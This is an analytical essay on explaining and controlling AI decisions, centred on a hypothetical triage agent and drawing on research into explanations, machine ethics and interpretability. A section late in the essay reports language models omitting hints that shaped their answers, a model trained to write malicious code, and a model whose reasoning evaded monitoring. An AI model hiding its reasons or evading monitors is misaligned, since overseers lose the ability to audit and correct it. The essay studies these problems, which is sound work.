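Van der Waa and colleagues say that in tasks this complex, agents cannot yet work out which alternative a person has in mind when they ask only "why?" They think contrastive explanations are feasible when there are only two options, when the alternative is always the same, or when the person has time to state it. A hospital could always use the next higher level of care as the alternative, since that is what the patient has missed.

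Comparisons between patients or between times may help her more. If she asks why the nurse got intensive care and the carpenter did not, she learns that her priorities reversed the order of severity. If she asks why the carpenter would have got intensive care last night, the answer might be that she added the priorities for gender and family this morning. Without those two, he would have scored 2.5.

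*Contrastive* explanations are easy to confuse with *counterfactual* ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as exploring how a minimal change to the input could lead to a different outcome. For the carpenter, one would be "With a child, he would have gone to intensive care." This is true, because he would have scored 2.5. Suppose this appals the physician, and she changes her answer on family to "no priority". The next patient like him will score 2.25 and still go to the ward, because she has to drop two priorities to change the result. A counterfactual about the patient therefore doesn't tell her how to change the rule, but one about her instructions would, such as "He would have gone to intensive care if you had set only two of these priorities."

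The explanation by values has the advantage of showing her whose instructions the agent applied. But she might recognise her own answers in the list and approve of every one, because it is easy to agree with a value when nobody mentions what was given up for it. The word "priority" suggests a competition, but nothing in the list suggests that a sicker man lost out. The explanation would be much better if it added: "These counted for more than the severity of his symptoms."

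The explanation by consequences is the most likely to make her look at the decision again, because it shows what the carpenter stands to lose. But the rule contains no estimate of survival, so these figures cannot be why he went to the ward. Five of the health professionals in the triage study made this mistake when they took survival statistics from one agent for an account of its reasoning, though the researchers had not presented them as one.

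Predicted consequences can also change how people judge a decision. Miller describes an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care that it will harm the environment. Of the respondents, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. If the carpenter's family learn that the agent predicted a lower chance of survival and sent him to the ward anyway, they may well see the harm as deliberate. The physician should expect this reaction, but it doesn't justify withholding the figures from her.

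The physician believes her priorities only decide between competing patients, and none of the five explanations fully corrects this. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an approach to such misunderstandings, which is to compare the robot's actual model with what the person believes it to be and explain the relevant difference. For this physician, the explanation could be: "Your priorities count even when nobody else is waiting." That would help her with the carpenter and every later patient. But the designer has to guess what she believes, or the agent has to find out.

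### Agents that answer questions

An agent that lets the physician ask follow-up questions depends less on such guesses. Such an agent is easiest to build when it works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a model by Harbers and colleagues in which the agent keeps a log. When someone asks about an action, an algorithm searches the log and selects the beliefs and goals that explain it. People explain one another's behaviour in much the same way, and Miller cites an argument that they will expect machines to explain themselves this way too.

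The questionnaire for *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which includes full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, describes a robot that mixes pancake ingredients by hand because it has no electric mixer. The robot explains that it wants to make pancake mix, that it wants to make pancakes, and that it has no mixer. If the listener is wondering why it didn't use a mixer, only the last part helps, because both goals were equally good reasons to use one. A full explanation covers many possible contrasts, but the listener has to find the part she needs.

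In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) adapted programmers' methods for debugging such agents so that ordinary users could question a robot. The program records a trace of events as it runs, and the software searches that trace for the answer. Miller mentions related work by Michael Winikoff on two other questions for such agents, "Why don't you believe ...?" and "Why didn't you do ...?"

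Suppose the triage agent worked this way, with a separate plan and condition for each level of care. The physician asks why it didn't send the carpenter to intensive care. The software looks up that plan's condition, a score of at least 2.5, and reports that he scored 2.0. She asks why he scored 2.0 and gets the five numbers. She asks why his profession counted against him, and the software shows her the answer she gave on the questionnaire. Her three questions have taken her from a decision she dislikes to an instruction she can change. She also chose the contrast herself, so nobody had to guess it.

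The weakness of this arrangement is that she has to ask for an explanation. People ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, according to the social science that *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) summarises. One more patient going to the ward on a busy night is not surprising, so she may not ask. A hospital that relies on the button should therefore also have the agent give an explanation unprompted whenever a patient's symptoms alone would have got him more care than he received.

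People also ask questions that aren't about any one decision. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collects users' questions for robots, including how a robot decides which household task to do first, whether it ever misplaces things, and whether other people can give it tasks. The physician might ask before her shift, "Do you ever send severely ill patients to the ward?" The true answer is yes, if they fit none of her four priorities. If no such patient has arrived yet, the software can't find this answer in a trace and would have to search the rule itself. That is easy here, because three levels of symptoms and four yes-or-no characteristics give only 48 kinds of patient, but a similar search of a large neural network might be impossible.

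### Reasons derived from moral principles

The physician's questions led back to her own answers on a form, not to a moral principle, because the program doesn't contain one. Some researchers in machine ethics want to build agents that decide by weighing moral reasons, so that the same reasons could be used to explain the decision.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* works this out for a care robot that serves three patients and has to recharge its battery. A patient's call may mean anything from a request for water to a need for resuscitation. The robot doesn't learn which until it arrives, because patients who could state the urgency might be tempted to call everything urgent. It has only probabilities. Each time it has to choose between answering a call and recharging, it goes through three steps:

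1. For each thing the call might mean, it applies the moral principles that cover that case. Each result is a reason for answering or for recharging. The strength of the reason is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle.
2. It adds up the reasons for each option.
3. It adds the option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary work, and takes the option with the higher total.

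Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90 per cent chance that the patient wants water. The principle of answering urgent calls has an importance of 100. The robot's battery is too low to fetch water and get back to the charger, and the principle of recharging in such cases has an importance of 5. The moral reasons come to 0.1 × 100 = 10 for answering and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for recharging. If answering has a usefulness of 2 and recharging 6, adding these gives totals of 12 and 10.5, so the robot answers. Because it stores these reasons, it could later report that a one-in-ten chance of saving a life outweighed its need to recharge, and anyone could check the calculation.

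With a 5 per cent chance of resuscitation, the totals are 7 and 10.75, so the robot leaves to recharge. The framework's designers admit that it cannot guarantee the robot will always try to save a life. They claim only that its behaviour is always "justifiable", and they would let moral principles override everything else in more dangerous systems. Whether leaving the patient is justifiable depends on the numbers someone chose for the two principles, so a good explanation would have to include those numbers, or at least their effect.

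The paper also leaves open how to turn the stored reasons into a useful explanation. This is a serious gap, because the robot produces a reason for each principle that applies in each possible case. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible cases, and two principles for each would make 2,048 reasons, when people want only one or two. Removing whatever counts equally for both options would shorten the list, but someone would still have to decide which of the remaining reasons to mention.

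In the research manifesto *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose keeping moral reasoning separate from the system that makes the decision. An opaque system, such as a neural network, proposes an action. A second program, which they call an "ethico-legal governor", then searches a set of formally written moral and legal rules for reasons that would permit the action. They compare this to the way people, according to some psychologists, act on intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that the network need not be transparent as long as the reasons meet society's standards.

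Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor produces justifications. If it also blocks every action it can't justify, its reasons affect what happens, and a regulator who wants to keep a machine within the law may need nothing more. But in the case of the two men and the last bed, the guidelines permit either assignment, so the governor could have justified giving the bed to either man. The physician can't learn from its reason why the younger man got it. If the network favours married patients, the governor will find an acceptable reason every time and the preference will go unnoticed. Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggest using information about what triggered the network's decision to guide the search for reasons, which might reduce this problem.

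### Whether machine ethics and explainability need each other

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018), in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, argue that machine ethics and machine explainability need each other. They claim that even verified moral behaviour would not be enough to justify trust in a machine, so machine ethics needs explanations. They also argue that those explanations must refer to the machine's moral reasoning.

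The claim about trust is doubtful as it stands. If a reliable inspector had verified that a machine always behaves morally, we could presumably trust it on the inspector's word, much as we trust the well-tested medicines in London's example.

But an inspector can only compare a machine with its specification. Someone could check all 48 kinds of patient in an afternoon and confirm that the triage agent applies its rule perfectly, and the carpenter would still go to the ward. The physician is the one who knows what she meant by "priority", and an explanation lets her discover that the rule means something else. The better argument that machine ethics needs explanations is therefore that they expose mistakes in the moral rules. *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024) includes this among the benefits, noting that explanations can show where a machine's moral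 capacities are defective.

An example in the framework paper shows why trust is an awkward goal for an explanation. The care robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation, but resuscitating them would leave it without enough power to reach the charging station, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. The paper argues that the robot should not be built to leave, mainly because people who saw it leave would not trust it. But the robot could explain that it was leaving to save more lives. If the explanation satisfied people, their distrust would no longer be an objection to leaving. If they understood it and still thought the robot should have stayed, the explanation would have done its job even though it lowered their trust.

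An explanation does not always have to refer to moral reasoning in the machine. The triage agent has no moral principles, only scores and questionnaire answers, yet the physician still learned what she most needed to know from a contrastive explanation. Speith's 2024 paper suggests that a machine's moral constraints could be a basis for its explanations, but does not develop the idea.

A weaker version of the claim is right. Somebody has to judge which inputs are morally significant, or the physician may hear about a patient's blood pressure but never about his marital status. A designer can judge five inputs by hand, but for thousands would need software that can pick out the morally significant ones. That software would need some of the moral knowledge that machine ethics tries to supply. But software that can recognise a morally respectable reason can also give one that had no effect on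 the decision.

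## Does the explanation report what happened inside the machine?

A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced a decision, while a plausible one only has to be something the listener would accept as the cause. An explanation can be both, but the physician can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it, because whether she finds it plausible depends on what she already believes rather than on what happened in the machine.

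Suppose again that the triage agent prefers married patients and gives the younger man the last bed because he is married. The screen reads, "He is younger, and age counted for more than fitness." The physician disagrees with this ranking and tells the agent to put fitness first. The next night, two equally fit women need one bed. The agent gives it to the married one, and the reason shown on the screen is a small difference in blood pressure. The agent still prefers married patients because the physician corrected a reason it had never used.

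If the screen had shown no reason, the physician would have known that she lacked one. She might then have called the manufacturer, tested the agent on invented patients, or assigned the last bed herself. The false explanation removes her motive to do any of this, and she will repeat it in good faith to the older man's family. An unfaithful explanation therefore usually damages moral control more than no explanation does. The difference is smaller if the physician would have trusted the agent even without an explanation.

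### What a short explanation may leave out

Charisi and colleagues think that any readable account of a complex system is partly inaccurate or a lie, and they compare it to telling a child that babies come from a shop. But the shop story is made up, while a simplification such as "the baby grew inside its mother" leaves out nearly everything and is still true. Omissions matter when they mislead the listener about what made the difference to the outcome.

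Suppose the younger man's age adds 0.2 to his lead over the older man, and a thousand minor details add 0.001 each. Without the difference in age, he would still lead by 1.0, so an explanation that names only age is misleading. Now suppose the minor details nearly cancel out and leave him 0.01 behind before age is counted. Then age decides the outcome, and the agent can leave out the thousand details without misleading anyone. A designer can distinguish these cases by removing the factor that the explanation names and checking whether the decision changes.

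So the dilemma arises only when no small set of factors settled the decision. In those cases, the agent should report that it has no short answer. The physician then knows that she may want to decide for herself, even without a reason she can assess.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should avoid the problem by using interpretable models from the start. People can follow how an interpretable model works, as with a short list of rules, so the model serves as its own explanation. She criticizes the common practice of building a simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting the imitation as an explanation. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that matches the original 90 per cent of the time gets the original's decision wrong in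 one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

A second model could match all of the first model's results and still reach them in a different way. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release from jail. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A judge who read this would wrongly conclude that the software used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the program's scores. COMPAS is secret, so Rudin claims only that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and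 criminal history.

In the hospital, the explanation could leave out a bad reason instead of adding a false one. If older patients are more often widowed, a second model given only patients' ages could reproduce much of the agent's preference for married patients. The physician would then read that the decision was based on age.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful features. She says a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using more factors also gives staff more chances to enter one wrongly. If they mistype one factor in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

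The COMPAS score also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. If the score came from three visible rules, they would see at once what they had to add.

This argument is strong when applied to how an agent ranks patients, because a hospital can write a ranking by age and fitness as a visible rule. But people don't always understand a rule they can see, as the carpenter's case showed. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" also goes too far if we apply it to single decisions, because a statement like "He would not have got the bed if he had been older" can be true of a network with billions of parts.

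Rudin's evidence mostly concerns tables of named features. An agent that reads doctors' notes and discusses patients with staff is likely to be a language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Nobody knows how to rewrite a language model as a short list of rules. Rudin would probably tell the hospital not to use one in deciding who gets the last bed, which is good advice for the ranking itself.

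### When a robot may mislead

So far the argument has assumed that a machine shouldn't give its user a false account. In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), however, Matthias argues that it is sometimes permissible for robots to deceive people. Users who know little about robotics often misunderstand what a robot can do, especially when it talks to them. One could accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them even if the robot never produces a false sentence. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) cite Matthias's view that a robot is involved in a kind of deception if it appears to have feelings or mental abilities it lacks.

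Matthias thinks such deception can be permissible if it meets certain criteria, which he derives by considering trust, the user's autonomy and how deceptive communication erodes trust. In some cases, he thinks deceiving the user may even be the right thing to do. Sharkey and Sharkey quote the British "principles of robotics", which are stricter about vulnerable users. Under these principles, robots should not be designed to exploit such users through deception. Sharkey and Sharkey want a more detailed account of what counts as deception and who should be responsible for it.

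A toy animal that seems pleased to see a care-home resident may do her some good and little harm. A false reason for a decision is worse than this pretence when the listener is accountable for the decision, because it interferes with the listener's autonomy just as they are trying to use it.

In a harder case, a care robot might tell a confused patient that the garden is closed, when it really won't open the door because he got lost there last week. Perhaps it may give him this kinder explanation, but his nurse must be able to get the real reason because she is responsible for keeping him indoors.

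### People misreport their own reasons too

It would be unfair to demand more faithful explanations from a machine than people can give, and people's own explanations are often less faithful than they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

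In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had seen this pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had influenced them. For some words, though, more students claimed to have been influenced than could have been.

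Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly cause such choices, rather than by looking inward at what happened. The best evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this view, people's reports are accurate when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

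The study has limits, which Nisbett and Wilson mostly acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't rule out that people could report their reasons accurately in some conditions, such as after training in paying attention or when interrupted in the middle of a decision. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) notes that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

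A physician who has spent ten minutes weighing two patients against each other probably knows more about her reasons than a shopper choosing stockings does. Still, the findings weaken the earlier argument that long experience of people entitles us to trust their stated reasons more than a machine's. A machine's reasons are also easier to test, because a hospital can give its agent the same two cases a thousand times and change one detail each time, while a physician would remember the first time.

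### Written reasoning and the hints it leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit factors that affect the answer, because the network also does a great deal of computing between words. It seems a better source than an explanation written afterwards, though, because the model uses it to reach the answer.

In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attached misleading hints to questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint, doing so as little as 25 per cent of the time for some kinds of hint.

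Young ran a larger test of this sort on twelve models that anyone can download. He used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer from a leaked document. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the written reasoning and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

| Written reasoning | Final answer | Share of responses |
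|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not mention it | 55.4% |
| Does not mention it | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Does not mention it | Does not mention it | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about 67 per cent of these responses, compared with about 12 per cent for someone who read the reasoning. The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning varied by model, from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 final answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 59 per cent of responses mentioned it in both the reasoning and the final answer, but when it came from improperly obtained information, 63 per cent mentioned it only in the reasoning.

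These numbers are rough. A response containing "the professor may be wrong" would count as mentioning the hint, even without any acknowledgment that the model relied on it. Young also counted a model as influenced whenever its wrong answer matched the hint, so some of the responses that mention no hint may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. He reports that the choice of scoring method alone can change a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. His companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found a spread of 50 points between models. Language models therefore have no general faithfulness rate that a hospital could look up, so the hospital would have to test the model it uses.

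Suppose someone has typed "brother of a hospital donor" at the bottom of the younger man's card. If the agent resembles most of these models, the donor is more likely to appear in its reasoning than in the explanation it shows the physician. The hospital should therefore keep the reasoning and let someone read it. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the donor either, that is only weak evidence that the donor didn't affect the decision.

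Models also leave things out of their explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined cases in which models reached answers through plainly illogical shortcuts without admitting it. The researchers gave these solutions back to the same models in a new session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 confirmed cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. This may overstate the models' awareness, because the same model also raised 40 false alarms in a set of 69 questions. The results do suggest that a second reading by a model can catch some bad reasoning, though with a lot of wasted checking.

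### Can a model detect what is going on inside it?

In the hint tests, the researchers knew what they had shown the model but not what was happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by creating the internal state himself. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity when it received the request "Tell me about dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and treated the difference as the model's pattern for dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

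Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and only when Lindsey planted the pattern at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a thought. To test whether the planted patterns simply made the model more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey also planted them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It did not answer yes more often. Random patterns had to be stronger for the model to notice them, and it then noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test with nothing planted in half the trials, so a model that always answered yes would be wrong half the time.

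Lindsey requires a model's self-report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence requirement is close to Nozick's test for knowledge. The model must also not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier words, and it must in some sense have registered the state before describing it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

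Another of his experiments comes closer to the question "Did you mean to do that?" He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's internal activity just before the reply, it answered that the word was intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

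These results show that some self-reports are grounded in what happens inside the model, which was not obvious beforehand, but such reports are of limited use to the physician. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the planted concept. In one trial the model reported no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm, although "ocean" was the word he had planted. Even successful reports contained colourful details that he could not verify and thought the model might have made up.

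A "no" from such a model is much weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone has planted a concept, and every failure to report it counts as a "no". After a "no", the chance is still 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. A preference for married patients would probably be harder to report than a single strong concept, because it is spread across many decisions and nothing marks it as unusual.

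### Looking inside instead of asking

A hospital might do better to examine the network directly. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a tool for reading concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. Take the network's activity at some stage of its processing, h, and its activity at the final stage, just before it produces a word. The tool estimates how a small change in h would change the final activity, both at that word and at later ones:

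J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in h)

Averaging over a thousand varied prompts separates what an internal pattern tends to make the model write from its effect in one text. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into words gives a short ranked list. For example, the list showed that a model reading computer code had detected a bug. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

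The concepts on such lists matter to the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that when "France" is active in this way, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. With these patterns suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss whether this resembles conscious access in people. The physician only needs to know whether "married" appears on the list when the agent compares the two men.

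If the tool finds marital status among the concepts the model could report, that is a good reason to investigate. If it doesn't, marital status may still have determined the decision. Reportable concepts are a small part of the model's processing, so even a model that reported everything it could would leave out most of what happened. The tool is also approximate. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output for the first third of the network is mostly noise.

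Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that these findings came largely from such tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore behave better while its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to why it acts as it does. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

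Future model designs may add to the difficulty. Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no one could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

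### What the physician may infer

A model's account of its decision is a hypothesis about what would have changed that decision. The physician has some reason to take the account seriously, especially if it includes a discreditable factor, such as the patient's marital status or the fact that he is a donor's brother. She has much less reason to conclude that a factor played no part just because the account omits it.

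A tester can check the hypothesis without trusting the model by swapping details on the two men's cards, as in the test for tracking. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version of the cards perhaps twenty times and compare how often each man gets the bed. The hospital could then do the same with two hundred pairs of past patients. If changing only marital status reverses thirty of those decisions, the agent uses marital status, even if its explanations never mention it.

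The cases should look like ordinary work, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The tester should be independent of the manufacturer and not rely only on a copy of the same model to judge the results. The hospital also has to repeat the tests whenever the manufacturer updates the agent.

No one can test every combination of details about a patient, since twenty yes-or-no details already make more than a million, and marital status might matter only for men over seventy. The written reasoning and the tools for looking inside a network are most useful here, because they can suggest which details to vary. A visible rule for ranking patients would spare the hospital most of this work, which is a practical argument for Rudin's advice wherever such a rule is possible.

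The physician can't run these tests while sixteen patients wait, so the hospital has to run them before her shift and show her the results. If the results support the agent's explanation, she can tell the older man's family that age was the reason, and defend or regret that rule. If nobody has run the tests, she can truthfully tell the family only what the screen displayed and that she doesn't know whether it was the reason.

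## Which moral decisions can be left to the machine, and on whose values?

A hospital that can't be sure why its agent chose the younger man could give the agent better moral rules and check that it follows them, or take all moral decisions away from it. Researchers have defended both responses, and some think nobody should build machines that make moral decisions.

### Building ethics in

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson are among the best-known advocates of building ethics into machines. One of their examples is a system that reminds a patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the system can accept this, remind him again later or tell his doctor. The choice depends on how much weight is given to his health and how much to his right to decide for himself. The Andersons collected ethicists' verdicts on such cases and used a program to find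 a principle that fitted all the verdicts. People can read this principle, and the machine can apply it to new cases.

The best argument for this approach is that a robot's design already settles a question about the patient's freedom, even if its designers never thought about it. This is true whether the robot ignores every refusal or phones the doctor at once. The Andersons would at least make the answer explicit, and they would restrict such machines to areas where ethicists agree. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* objects to restrictions of this kind because a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and keeping a machine idle gives up its benefits. This objection is strong when the agent is alone overnight and a bed would stay empty unless it acted. It is weaker when a physician is on the ward, because the agent can leave the choice to her.

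The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. When the robot's ordinary control program proposes an attack, the governor checks it against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and its orders require it to, and it must choose a weapon and a position that keep the harm to civilians proportionate. Arkin argues that frightened or angry soldiers sometimes commit atrocities, whereas a robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait until it is sure of its target. He thinks such robots could eventually behave better than soldiers do, even if not perfectly.

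Arkin paired the governor with a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, it shows the operator what she is authorising and prompts her to accept responsibility explicitly. During the mission, it shows why the governor is withholding fire, and she can override the governor on the record. This directly attempts to meet the tracing condition, since a named person accepts responsibility in advance. But her acceptance is worth little if she can't predict what the robot will do. The explanations also come mainly when the governor withholds fire, but she needs them at least as much when the rules permit an attack that she would have refused.

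Matthias, who named the responsibility gap, argued against the ethical governor in 2011. An army writes its own rules of engagement and can loosen them before any mission, so whether a robot that obeys them is also ethical depends on who wrote them. The laws of war also leave much to judgement. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can call in an air strike, enter the building or withdraw. The law requires them to spare civilians and keep the harm proportionate, but it doesn't specify how many soldiers' lives to risk for people who may not be there. A governor would need a figure for that, and whoever supplied it would have made the moral decision long before the mission.

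### Keeping moral decisions with people

Van Diggelen and his co-authors take nearly the opposite position to Arkin's. They hold that people must make every moral decision, although a machine may carry out a decision that a person has already made. They argue that machines can't appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. This reason is disputable, since a calm stranger might allocate beds more fairly than someone who feels every loss. A better argument for their rule is that someone can always answer for the choice.

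A decision that a machine makes is hard to distinguish from one that it only carries out. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three examples. A guided torpedo that hits its target only carries out the decision to launch it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound has a little more latitude. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has even more. They conclude that there is no clear boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

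The triage agent could fall anywhere on this scale, depending on the physician's instruction. If she tells it "younger first", she can work out who will get the last bed as soon as she sees the two cards, so the agent resembles the torpedo. If she tells it to "save as many patients as possible", the outcome depends on the agent's estimates of survival. If she tells it to "use good judgement", she has handed the decision over to the agent.

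Van Diggelen and his co-authors also define a moral decision too broadly, as any decision that affects human values, including privacy and safety. By that standard, a surveillance drone makes a moral decision whenever it changes altitude, because flying lower shows it more of people's gardens. Their rule would leave machines with very little to do. They must mean decisions in which values conflict seriously enough to need a person's attention, but then someone has to recognise those decisions as they come up.

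In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins drew a more sweeping conclusion, that none of the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents is convincing. They argued that a machine can work in a morally charged place without reasoning about morality, as a hospital's lifts do. Preventing harm is a matter of safety, which engineers have long handled without moral agents. People who hope machines will reason better than humans assume a standard of better moral reasoning that philosophers don't have. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore wanted companies to stop selling artificial moral agents until developers could give good reasons for them.

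This seems right about lifts and lawnmowers, but a triage agent that ranks patients by age is making a moral choice between them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that a hospital shouldn't use such an agent. That is a reasonable answer when the decision is who gets the last bed, and it agrees with van Diggelen's rule. But if the agent handles the routine patients, something has to detect the cases that aren't routine. For this purpose, van Diggelen and colleagues accept a light form of machine morality, in which the machine recognises a moral choice and leaves it to a person.

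They also concede that if all the values in a machine's moral model come from people, one might argue that people indirectly control its decisions, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control for highly capable machines in complex settings. How much of the dispute remains depends on how those values get into the model.

### How values get in, and who can change them

Values are easiest to inspect when someone has written them down. Louise Dennis and colleagues developed the ranked list of principles described at the start, and in 2016 they applied it to cases such as an unmanned aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Software can prove that such an agent always takes the least bad option according to its list, but not that the agent has correctly identified which principles each option would breach. A strict ranking also doesn't account for how serious each breach is. If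 "do not injure people" is above "do not damage property", the aircraft must destroy a power station to spare one person a sprained ankle. But anyone who finds this absurd can trace it to the order of those two principles.

Whether the user should be allowed to reorder the lines is a separate question. Some philosophers have proposed letting passengers in self-driving cars set the car's ethics, for instance with a dial that runs from protecting the passenger to protecting others. *Responsible Autonomy* observes that an owner who puts pleasure first will tend to get a car that protects the passenger, while one who values benevolence will get a car that protects pedestrians. It cites the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that cultures share much the same basic values but rank them differently, so a manufacturer can't simply look up the right ranking.

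It makes more sense for the law to set limits that protect other people, and for the passenger to choose within them, than to leave the choice entirely to the passenger. The argument for the dial is that the car acts on the passenger's behalf, but the pedestrian bears the risk of the passenger's choice and has no say in it. If all passengers chose to protect themselves, the roads could also become more dangerous for all of them.

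The same applies to the physician. She will answer for the agent's decisions, but the beds aren't hers, and the patients have a stake in how she ranks them. A hospital could let her decide whether fitness counts for more than age, but forbid her to use marital status.

Getting her priorities into the agent is called value elicitation. In the triage questionnaire, she stated which groups she favoured, but the researchers decided by how much. An alternative is to show her pairs of invented patients and work out the weights from her choices. If she would give the last bed to a fit 70-year-old over an unfit 60-year-old, being fit counts for more to her than being ten years younger. If she would also give it to an unfit 45-year-old over a fit 74-year-old, being fit counts for less than being 29 years younger. More pairs would narrow the range, and she could read the result as a sentence: "Being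 fit counts for about as much as being twenty years younger." If that seemed wrong to her, she could change it before any real patient needed a bed.

Programs can also infer values from what people do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think this is probably not enough, because people systematically depart from the rational behaviour that such programs assume. An agent that learned this way from the physician's colleagues could treat their preference for married patients as a value. She couldn't check for that the way she can check her answers on a form.

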